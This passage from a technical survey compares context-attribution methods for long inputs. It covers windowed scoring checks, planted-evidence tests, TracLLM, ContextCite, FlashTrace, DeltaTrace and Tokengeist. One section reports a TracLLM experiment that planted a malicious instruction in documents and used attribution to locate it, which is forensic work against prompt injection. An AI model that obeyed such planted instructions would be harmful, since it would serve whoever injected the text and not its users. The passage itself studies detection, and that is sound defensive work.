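Peebles and colleagues prove this identity with one sign per coordinate and credit an earlier proof to Hutchinson. Their main text also gives a shorter version that omits a factor of 2. Using one sign per window leaves only the interactions that cross a boundary, whereas one sign per coordinate would also include interactions inside a window. Squaring the cross-boundary interactions prevents those between different pairs of windows from cancelling.

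Suppose the target in the contract varies smoothly with the strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$ of the three passages, as $0.1a + 0.5b + 0.2c + 3.4ab$. The quadratic form is then +6.8 when windows 1 and 4 have the same sign and −6.8 when they differ. Its variance is 46.24, and dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives 3.4.

Peebles and colleagues typically drew only two sets of signs at a time, which is enough when errors average out over many training steps. On a single input, the signs of windows 1 and 4 would either match in both sets or differ in both half of the time, and the estimated variance would then be zero. With ten sets, the chance that they match in all ten or differ in all ten is 1 in 512.

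The calculation does not even require second derivatives. If $x$ is the full input and $\epsilon$ a small step,

$$z^\top H z \approx \frac{f(x + \epsilon z) - 2f(x) + f(x - \epsilon z)}{\epsilon^2}$$

Ten sets of signs take 21 forward passes, regardless of the number of windows, and need no backward pass, which would use a lot of memory. For 196 windows, this takes far less compute than pair masking. However, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the value Peebles and colleagues used, rounding errors of 0.001 in each log-probability could change the result by up to 0.4.

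If the variance is large, one Hessian-vector product with $\Delta_k$ estimates window $k$'s interactions with all the other windows, so 196 products would cover every pair.

This check describes the target only near the full input. If the effect of A and B levels off once both are at half strength, the second derivatives at full strength are zero, even though masking would show an interaction of 3.4.

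Larger steps avoid this. Start halfway between the masked and the real embeddings and move each window by half of $\Delta_k$ in the direction of its sign. One pass then contains all the windows with a positive sign, and the other contains the rest. In practice, this means dividing the windows at random into two groups, $S$ and $\bar S$, and computing

$$d(S) = g(\text{all}) - g(S) - g(\bar S)$$

where $g$ is the gain over the question alone. Without interactions between windows, $d(S)$ is zero for every split. In the contract, it is 3.4 whenever windows 1 and 4 are in different groups. Ten splits take 20 passes, and the chance that a given pair of windows is never separated is 1 in 1,024.

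Random splits can also fail. Suppose three windows each contain one clue, and any two clues are enough to give the answer. Every split puts at least two clues in one group and at most one in the other, so $d(S)$ is always zero. The sum check catches this case because no window has any effect by itself.

The results for five versions of the contract show how the checks complement each other:

| Evidence | Gap to best window | Full effect minus sum of windows | Largest interactions from pair masking | Largest discrepancies from random splits |
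|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B work only together | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| A and B are independent clues | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two copies of the payment date | 0.2 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Three copies of the payment date | 0.2 | −8.0 | 0 | −4.0 |
| One joint pair and one repeated pair | 1.8 | 0 | 1.5 and −1.5 | 1.5 and −1.5 |

### Do the scores change when the windows move?

Another approach is to repeat the attribution with different windows and record how much each token's score changes:

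$$\text{range}_i = \max_c \phi_i^{(c)} - \min_c \phi_i^{(c)}$$

where $c$ runs over the window settings. Three settings are a sensible minimum: the original windows, the same length with the boundaries shifted by half a window, and windows twice as long. With overlapping windows, one can also change the stride.

Suppose passage A is at token 400 and passage B is at token 700. Disjoint 512-token windows starting at token 0 separate them, and A's Shapley value is 0.1. If the boundaries shift by 256 tokens, both passages fall in the same window and A's Shapley value rises to 1.8.

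For leave-one-out on 2,048 tokens, the three settings process 25%, 22% and 50% as many tokens as full-length masking, so running all three takes almost as much computation as not using windows. The check makes more sense for a 100,000-token input, where the three runs together process about 2% as many tokens as full-length masking.

Position in the window and attention sinks can change scores even when no tokens interact across a boundary, so any changes should be compared with those for filler. Unchanged scores are even weaker evidence that no interaction was missed. If A and B are 1,500 tokens apart, windows of 512 and 1,024 tokens always separate them, and A scores 0.1 every time. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* also warns that highly consistent rankings can be unfaithful.

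Stability under changes that leave the window boundaries in place does not show whether windowing lost anything. Pramanik and colleagues, for example, varied the decoding settings, which affect how the model chooses its words but not where the windows begin and end. Three quality measures changed by an average of 0.8% for full HETA and 0.9% for the default version, which uses windows on long inputs.

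### Can the method recover planted evidence?

One can also run the planted-evidence experiment described earlier on the document itself, by inserting two facts that the model must combine. This keeps the length, surrounding text and windows the same as in the real task. The result shows whether the method can detect such a dependency, but not whether the original answer has one.

Variable tracking is a convenient template. According to *Learning how to Forget* (2026), RULER, a generator of long-context tests, includes this task and a retrieval task that hides one "special magic number" in repetitions of "The grass is green". The retrieval task can serve as a single-fact control. The planted values should be arbitrary, so that the model cannot already know them, and should not conflict with anything else in the document. When Zhang and colleagues gave a model three conflicting passwords, it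 consistently preferred the first.

A single-fact test is not enough to detect the loss. *Elastic Threshold Attention* (2026) gives an example from sparse attention, which saves computation by letting the model use only part of the text. At 2,048 tokens, accuracy with full attention was 87.0% both on retrieving one fact and on two-step variable tracking. With H2O, a sparse method, it fell to 25.0% on the single fact and 0.9% on the two-step task. These figures are for the model's answers, not attribution, but they show that the same loss of context can do more damage when the answer depends on two facts.

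The model must also be able to solve the task. In the same experiments, average accuracy across four tasks with full attention fell from 85.0% at 2,048 tokens to 55.6% at 4,096. Stronger models have less trouble. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) found that frontier models, including GPT-5, scored close to 100% on synthetic two-step questions with inputs from 10,000 to 1 million characters.

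A correct answer does not show that the model used both facts. Ordinary multi-hop datasets mark a chain of supporting passages, but a model may answer from only one of them. *REALHOP* (2026) distinguishes sufficient evidence, which is enough for the answer, from necessary evidence, without which the model no longer answers correctly. Experimenters should therefore first check that the model fails when given either planted fact alone.

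Scoring also needs care. Zhang and colleagues placed a secret message at depths from 10% to 90% of the prompt and measured the hit ratio, the share of the total score that lands on the system prompt, the secret message and the question. A method could reach 100% by giving all the credit to the question, without giving any to the secret message. The hit ratio also falls as filler is added, even if the method gets no worse at telling evidence from filler. On Mistral-7B, AT2, a method based on a learned linear model, had a hit ratio of 20.4% at 1,000 tokens and 5.6% at 10,000. Giving every token the same score would have produced 7.2% and 0.72%, so AT2 went from 2.8 times that baseline to 7.8 times.

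For two planted facts, the earlier criterion that both must rank above all the filler is better. A random ranking of 64 passages would meet it about once in 2,000 attempts. If all 59 of 59 attempts at a given distance succeed, the failure rate at that distance is below about 5% with 95% confidence.

The distance at which recovery fails helps identify the cause. With 512-token windows and a stride of 256, under the coverage rule, recovery should start to fall once the facts are more than 256 tokens apart and fail at 512 or more. Doubling the window and the stride should move this range to between 512 and 1,024 tokens. If recovery falls at the same distances with both window sizes, the cause is more likely to be the attribution method.

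Conversations need a further test because the model may output the delivery date in a reply and later use that reply instead of the original passage. *Tokengeist* (2026) tests the hypothesis that one round of attribution finds locally relevant text but misses such chains. It compares ordinary attribution with a version that repeatedly traces the sources of the text it finds, for up to eight steps. A conversation constructed with a known intermediate reply would show whether windowed scores identify only the reply or also the original fact.

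### Deciding whether to trust the scores

The following procedure combines the checks for a complete method with isolated windows. The 10% threshold is a judgement, and interactions among filler windows may justify a higher or lower one.

1. Run the full input, each disjoint window and the question alone. If the full effect is close to zero, the text did little to raise the probability of the answer, and a ranking of its tokens will be hard to interpret.
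2. Subtract the windows' gains from the full effect. If the difference is more than 10% of the full effect, do not use the windowed scores as they are.
3. If the difference is small, divide the windows at random into two groups ten times. Reject the scores if any split gives a discrepancy above the same threshold.
4. If either check fails, find the interacting windows by masking pairs, starting with coarse blocks on a long input. Then score those windows together, with the question attached, and repeat the sum check.
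5. If both checks pass, shift the boundaries by half a window and score the text again. Trust the ranking only if the highest-scored passages stay the same.
6. Before using the method on many similar documents, plant two-part dependencies at several distances in a few of them. Do not rely on the method for evidence farther apart than the distance at which recovery begins to fail.

In the contract, the scores fail at step 2 after six passes, four of them a quarter of the full length. Ten more passes identify windows 1 and 4. Scoring these two windows together raises A from 0.1 to 1.8 and B from 0.5 to 2.2, both above the irrelevant price review.

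## Which methods keep long-range effects without scoring every pair?

Leave-one-out masking on the full text keeps long-range effects, but it takes one full-length pass per token. Several methods need far fewer passes and still run the model on the full-length input. Some score whole passages before individual words, some estimate many scores from a limited set of masked inputs, and others trace the model's computation backward. Most return one score per token or passage, so they can rank both passages A and B highly without showing that the two interact.

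### Coarse-to-fine search

MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, starts with large units such as sentences. It scores each sentence with the rest of the input in place, splits a few of the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words, and scores again while leaving the other sentences whole. If the contract consists of 64 passages of 32 tokens, leave-one-out takes 64 passes to score the passages and 32 more to score the tokens in one chosen passage, compared with 2,048 to score every token.

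MExGen can also score units with L-SHAP, a local version of the Shapley value. L-SHAP masks a unit together with various combinations of its neighbours and leaves everything farther away in place. The distant passage B is therefore always present when L-SHAP scores passage A, so A scores 3.5, as it does under leave-one-out (apart from a constant factor in the formula). If A and B both give the payment date, the date is still available when either is masked, so both score 0. L-SHAP thus captures joint evidence at any distance but accounts for repetition only among neighbours.

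A third option, C-LIME, fits a linear model to five or ten masked inputs per unit and hides only a few units in each. This keeps the masked inputs close to the original, but if a fact appears twice, its importance shows only when the same input hides both copies. With 64 passages and 640 inputs that each hide two passages at random, the chance that at least one input hides both copies is about 27%.

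Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on news summaries and on questions about single paragraphs, so their results are of little use for judging how it handles evidence thousands of tokens apart. It also matters how many units one refines. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used MExGen to refine only the top-ranked sentence. In the contract, this would produce word scores in B but none in A.

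Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, search for the K passages that contributed most to an output:

1. Halve the text repeatedly until there are more than K groups of passages.
2. Score each group with an attribution method such as the Shapley value.
3. Keep the K best groups and remove the others from the input.
4. Halve the remaining groups and repeat until each contains one passage.

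With K = 2 and five random orders per round, 64 passages take 100 passes. The text shrinks every round, so these passes process as many tokens as 24 full-length ones. Sampling five orders over all 64 passages directly would take 320 passes, with as many tokens as about 163 full-length ones.

The first round can already discard a passage that matters only jointly. Suppose the contract's four groups contain A, the irrelevant price review C, filler and B:

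| How the groups get their scores | A | C | Filler | B | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group alone | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | B, C |
| Leave-one-out | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.9 | A, B |
| Exact Shapley value | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.2 | A, B |
| Sampled Shapley value, with A before B in every order | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.9 | B, C |

Once A is removed, later rounds can't recover it, and without A, B adds only 0.5. Sampling causes this failure when A enters before B in every sampled order. This happens in about one in 32 runs with five orders, and about one in a million with 20.

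Wang and colleagues noticed that averaging can dilute a passage's score in this way, so they average only the largest marginal contributions, such as the top 20%. A's score then rises from 1.8 to 3.5. Two copies of the payment date would also score high, at 4.0 each, so the adjusted scores can be used to find both kinds of evidence but not to tell them apart.

TracLLM with Shapley values provably finds every responsible passage if the output requires all of them, or if any one of them is enough, as long as K is at least the number of such passages. The proof assumes exact Shapley values and a model that either produces the output or does not. If an answer requires three passages and K is 2, the search has to discard one of them. Under the proof's assumptions, every remaining score is then zero, so the rest of the search is arbitrary.

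In their main test on long documents, Wang and colleagues inserted the same malicious instruction five times into each document and asked each method to find the passages containing it. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on documents from MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset with about 11,000 words per document:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
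| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| Sampled Shapley value | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |

One copy of the instruction is enough to change the output, so this is a test of repeated evidence. Leave-one-out does badly because removing one copy leaves the others in place. Running each passage alone, which is equivalent to using isolated one-passage windows, matches TracLLM with about 1% of the computation. MuSiQue's own questions need several passages, but the planted instruction overrides them. The results therefore do not measure how well TracLLM finds passages that affect the output only in combination, where it should have the advantage.

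### Fitting a model to masked inputs

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) runs the language model on random subsets of the passages and fits a linear model to the results. Each passage's weight is its score, and a penalty pushes most weights to zero. The default is 64 subsets, but Wang and colleagues used 500 so that its running time would be about the same as TracLLM's.

Suppose each subset includes each passage with probability one half. Without the penalty, an accurate fit gives A a weight of 1.8, B 2.2 and C 0.2, which are also their Shapley values. The linear model is wrong by 0.85 on every subset because it has no term for A and B together. If A and B both give the payment date, each has a weight of 2.0 and the error is 1.0.

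When both passages are present, the linear model underestimates the effect of joint evidence and overestimates that of repeated evidence, so the sign of the error shows which case applies. ContextCite reports only the model's weights, so it leaves out the interaction even though the masked runs contain it.

One could add a term for every pair, but 64 passages have 2,016 pairs and 1,000 passages have 499,500. SPEX and ProxySPEX, both from 2025, avoid testing every pair by assuming that only a few interactions are strong. To see why this helps, let $x$ be +1 for a passage that is present and −1 for one that is masked. The contract's gain is then

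$$g = 1.25 + 0.9\,x_A + 1.1\,x_B + 0.1\,x_C + 0.85\,x_A x_B$$

Five numbers describe the result for all $2^{64}$ subsets of the passages, and the interaction is 4 times the last coefficient, or 3.4. SPEX chooses its masks using patterns from error-correcting codes, so it can find the large terms without trying each one. ProxySPEX fits decision trees to the masked results and looks for interactions in the trees, which reduces the number of passes through the language model. Both methods report interactions at any distance, including those among three or more passages.

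The assumption fails when many passages independently support an answer. If ten passages each give the payment date, a random half of the text contains at least one of them in 1,023 of 1,024 cases. The target hardly ever changes, and the effect is spread over 1,023 terms of about 0.004 each. The opposite problem occurs when the answer requires all ten passages, because a random half almost never contains them all.

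### A few passes through the whole text

Relevance propagation works backward from the model's output, dividing the credit at each step among that step's inputs so that the total stays the same. AttnLRP, from Achtibat and colleagues (2024), adds rules for attention. According to *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), AttnLRP needs one backward pass for each token of the answer, so a long answer takes much longer to explain than a short one. It produces a score for each input token but none for interactions between tokens.

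AttnTrace (2025) uses attention weights from several forward passes on random subsets of the text. It also scores passages only individually. If each subset includes half of the passages, A and B appear together in only a quarter of the passes. The passes together cover the whole text, but they often omit one or both of the passages in a joint dependency.

FlashTrace, from Pan and colleagues, explains a whole span of output at once. It measures how much smaller the span's combined vector $Y$ becomes when one subtracts a source token's contribution $Z$:

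$$\max\big(0,\ \|Y\|_1 - \|Y - Z\|_1\big)$$

The saving comes from the order of the calculation. A source token passes the same vector $v_j$ to every later position and only the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ differs, so FlashTrace adds the weights first:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

For 1,000 output tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, this reduces the operations per source token in each layer from about 4.1 million to about 5,100.

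The measure cannot show that a token opposed the answer, because it never goes below zero. It can also miss a token that contributed. Suppose the output is a single number, and two tokens contribute 2 and −1, for a total of 1. Subtracting the first contribution leaves −1, which is the same size as the total, so the first token scores 0. Subtracting the second leaves 2, which is larger than the total, so the second token also scores 0.

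Pan and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 130 times over Information Flow Routes (IFR), an earlier method on which FlashTrace builds. FlashTrace took under 20 seconds and IFR over 38 minutes. That test used 5,000 output tokens and an input of only 100 tokens, so the figure describes long answers rather than long documents. On 2,048-token inputs from HotpotQA, a multi-hop question set, the times were much closer:

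| Method | Deletion score (lower is better) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.383 | 1.19 |
| IFR | 0.059 | 5.10 |
| FlashTrace | 0.036 | 3.58 |

The RISE deletion score is the average of the target as tokens are masked, starting with the highest-scored. FlashTrace improved this score to 0.025 at 4,096 tokens.

Memory can still be a problem because FlashTrace needs the attention weights of every layer. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, storing them in 16-bit precision would take 8.6 gigabytes at 2,048 tokens and about 20 terabytes at 100,000. Pan and colleagues suggest recomputing the weights in blocks, which takes more time.

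Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, use two forward runs and one backward pass. One run reads the original text, and the other has the source tokens masked. Instead of a gradient, DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs. When attention multiplies weights $P$ by values $V$, the change in the result is

$$\Delta(PV) = \bar{P}\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar{V}$$

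where the bars are averages over the two runs. The formula divides the interaction $\Delta P\,\Delta V$ equally between the weights and the values. The final token scores add up exactly to the change in the target, and they can be negative.

For a product $ab$ that rises from 0 to 1 as both inputs do, DeltaTrace gives each input ½, the same as the Shapley value. With three inputs, the result depends on the order in which the model multiplies them. If it computes $(ab)c$, then $c$ gets ½ and $a$ and $b$ get ¼ each, while the Shapley value gives each ⅓. DeltaTrace divides interactions among the tokens in this way, so it does not report them separately.

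Liang and colleagues repeated Pan and colleagues' variable-tracking tests with Qwen3-8B. This task suits the question of joint evidence, because the model needs every assignment in a chain. Both papers measured the share of the relevant tokens among the top 10% of scores:

| Chains in the prompt | Method | Pan and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, with two hops each | AttnLRP | 21% | 83% |
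| | FlashTrace | 70% | 72% |
| | DeltaTrace | – | 94% |
| One, with four hops | AttnLRP | 23% | 71% |
| | FlashTrace | 76% | 68% |
| | DeltaTrace | – | 71% |

FlashTrace's large lead over AttnLRP disappears in the second test. Liang and colleagues ranked only tokens in the body of the passage there, so AttnLRP may have done badly in the first test mainly because it gave high scores to the question or the instructions. They also let FlashTrace trace back three times instead of once.

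A stricter measure counts an example as a success only if a method finds every supporting fact within 30% of the text. On Qwen3-8B, AttnLRP succeeded on 42 of 48 HotpotQA examples, DeltaTrace on 41 and FlashTrace on 36. On Qwen3.5-9B, which combines full attention with a recurrent memory, DeltaTrace succeeded on 46 and FlashTrace on 28. These results are encouraging for evidence spread across several places, but 48 examples are too few to show whether AttnLRP or DeltaTrace is better on Qwen3-8B.

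### Tracing credit through generated text

A model that reasons before answering copies evidence from the prompt into its own text. If it writes "delivery is on 1 June" in its reasoning and then answers "1 July", an attribution of the answer may give most of the credit to the reasoning and little to passage A. In a pilot by Pan and colleagues on a single example, AttnLRP gave about 80% of the credit to the reasoning when it was short and over 90% when it was longer.

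FlashTrace therefore repeats the attribution with the reasoning as the new target, weighting each reasoning token by the credit it received before. If $w^{(k)}$ contains the input tokens' scores from step $k$ and $\rho_k$ is the share that went to the reasoning, the final scores are

$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \cdots$$

Suppose the first step attributes 10% to the input and 90% to the reasoning. If the second step attributes 30% of the reasoning's share to the input, the input's total after two steps is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37%.

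Pan and colleagues' ablation on MoreHopQA does not support their claim that the first repetition significantly improves faithfulness. The deletion score was 0.127 without repetition, 0.128 with one repetition and 0.133 with three. A second measure improved only from 0.209 to 0.205. These measures may be insensitive to the problem, because they rescore the reasoning along with the answer and so reward any token that affects the reasoning directly.

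*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) takes a similar approach. It builds a graph that shows how much each piece of generated text depended on the prompt and on earlier generated text, then combines the contributions along the graph's paths. It reports average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%.

*Tokengeist* applies the idea to whole conversations. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that travel insurance will pay a full refund. Ordinary attribution points to the previous turn, which only confirms the cancellation. Tokengeist finds an earlier turn in which the agent decided the customer was eligible, and traces that decision to the customer's health reason and an insurance record returned by a tool.

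At each step, Tokengeist scores all earlier turns with an existing attribution method, keeps up to three, and repeats the process on those the model wrote. When it reaches a tool's output, it jumps to the turn that called the tool. Tokengeist merges repeated visits to the same turn, so the number of attributions should not exceed the number of turns, which averages 27 in TauBench, a set of customer-service conversations. Without merging, three branches at each of eight steps could lead to thousands of attributions.

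On TauBench, repetition raised the average share of original sources found by the two best attention-based scorers from 18% to 87%. With AttnTrace and Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 35.5% to 76.8%. These figures measure agreement with dependency graphs that language models produced and people only partly checked, not which turns changed the model's answer.

Targets with two or more sources were the hardest. With plain attention weights, Tokengeist reached 52% on a score for correct links between turns, compared with 23% without repetition. The graph can show that the eligibility decision depended on both the health reason and the insurance record, but not whether the agent needed both or would have made the same decision with either one alone. Finding that out requires the usual four masked runs.

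### Combining a broad search with a close look

A practical procedure can search the full context for important passages, then measure interactions among only those passages, however far apart they are. For the 2,048-token contract with 64 passages, it works as follows:

1. Run the full text and the question alone. Mask each passage in the full text, then run each passage alone with the question.
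2. Keep the top two passages from each of these two rankings.
3. Put the selected passages together in their original order, add the question, and run every combination of them.
4. Check that the selected passages together produce the full effect, and that masking all of them in the full text removes it.
5. Mask the tokens of the selected passages one at a time. For passages that interact, also mask pairs of tokens with one from each passage.

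Masking passages finds the necessary ones and ranks B and A highest. Running each passage alone finds repeated ones and ranks B and C highest. Testing combinations of A, B and C shows an interaction of 3.4 between A and B and none with C.

With a 64-token question and answer attached to the short inputs, the passes add up as follows:

| Step | Passes | Tokens per pass | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
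| Full text and question alone | 2 | 2,048 and 64 | 2,112 |
| Mask each passage | 64 | 2,048 | 131,072 |
| Run each passage alone | 64 | 96 | 6,144 |
| Remaining combinations of A, B and C | 4 | 128 or 160 | 544 |
| Mask A, B and C in the full text | 1 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Mask each token of A, B and C | 96 | 160 | 15,360 |
| Mask token pairs between A and B | 1,024 | 160 | 163,840 |
| Total | 1,255 | | 321,120 |

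This takes as much computation as 157 full-length passes, or 8% of the computation for leave-one-out on every token, and it includes the token interactions between A and B.

If A, B and C together do not produce the full effect, the search may have missed some evidence, or the passages may need the surrounding text to make sense. In the second case, keeping the rest of the contract in place for all the later steps brings the total to about 1,190 full-length passes, or 58% of the computation for token-level leave-one-out. For a much longer text, masking large blocks first and then dividing the important ones, as in the earlier search for interacting windows, avoids a separate pass for every passage.

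The procedure can still miss a second route to the answer. Suppose that passage D states the payment date directly, while A and B together imply it. Masking any one of the three passages changes nothing, because the other route remains. When each passage is run alone, D scores 4.0, B 0.5 and A 0.1. The search selects D and B and may well leave out A.

Both checks in step 4 then pass. The selected passages produce the full effect because they include D, and masking them removes the effect because A does nothing without B. If someone corrected the date in D, expecting the answer to change, the model would still give the old one.

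Scoring random subsets of the passages would reveal this route. When each subset includes half of the passages, A raises the log-probability by 0.9 on average, compared with 0.2 for C. A ContextCite-style fit on 500 subsets should detect the difference easily, but would add about as much computation as 250 full-length passes.

The published accuracy figures come from different tasks and measures, so the following comparison leaves them out.

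| Method | Cost | Granularity | Interactions reported | Long-range effects kept | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MExGen | 5–10 passes per unit with C-LIME, 1 with leave-one-out | Sentences, then phrases or words | None | Joint evidence | Can miss distant repeated evidence |
| TracLLM | Grows with K × orders × log of the number of passages | Passages | None | Joint and repeated evidence, with Shapley scores | An early round can discard a needed passage |
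| ContextCite | 64 passes by default | Sentences or passages | None | Average effects across subsets | Gives joint and repeated evidence similar weights |
| SPEX and ProxySPEX | Many masked passes, fewer for ProxySPEX | Words or passages | Yes, including groups of three or more | Any strong interaction | Too many interactions, or an effect spread over many weak ones |
| AttnLRP | One backward pass per answer token | Tokens | None | Paths through the full text | Long answers, and credit that stops at the reasoning |
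| AttnTrace | Several forward passes | Passages | None | Attention to distant text | Random subsets separate joint evidence |
| FlashTrace | One forward run, plus an attribution pass per step | Tokens | None | Paths through the text and the reasoning | Cannot show opposition and may miss contributions that partly cancel |
| DeltaTrace | Two forward runs and one backward pass | Tokens | None, divides them among tokens | The full effect of the masked text | The division depends on how the model orders its calculations |
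| Tokengeist | Up to one attribution per turn | Conversation turns | None, only links between turns | Chains through earlier replies | Inherits errors from the scorer it uses |
| Combined procedure | Equivalent to 157 full-length passes here | Passages, then tokens | Yes, among selected passages | Joint and repeated evidence | A second route made of several passages |
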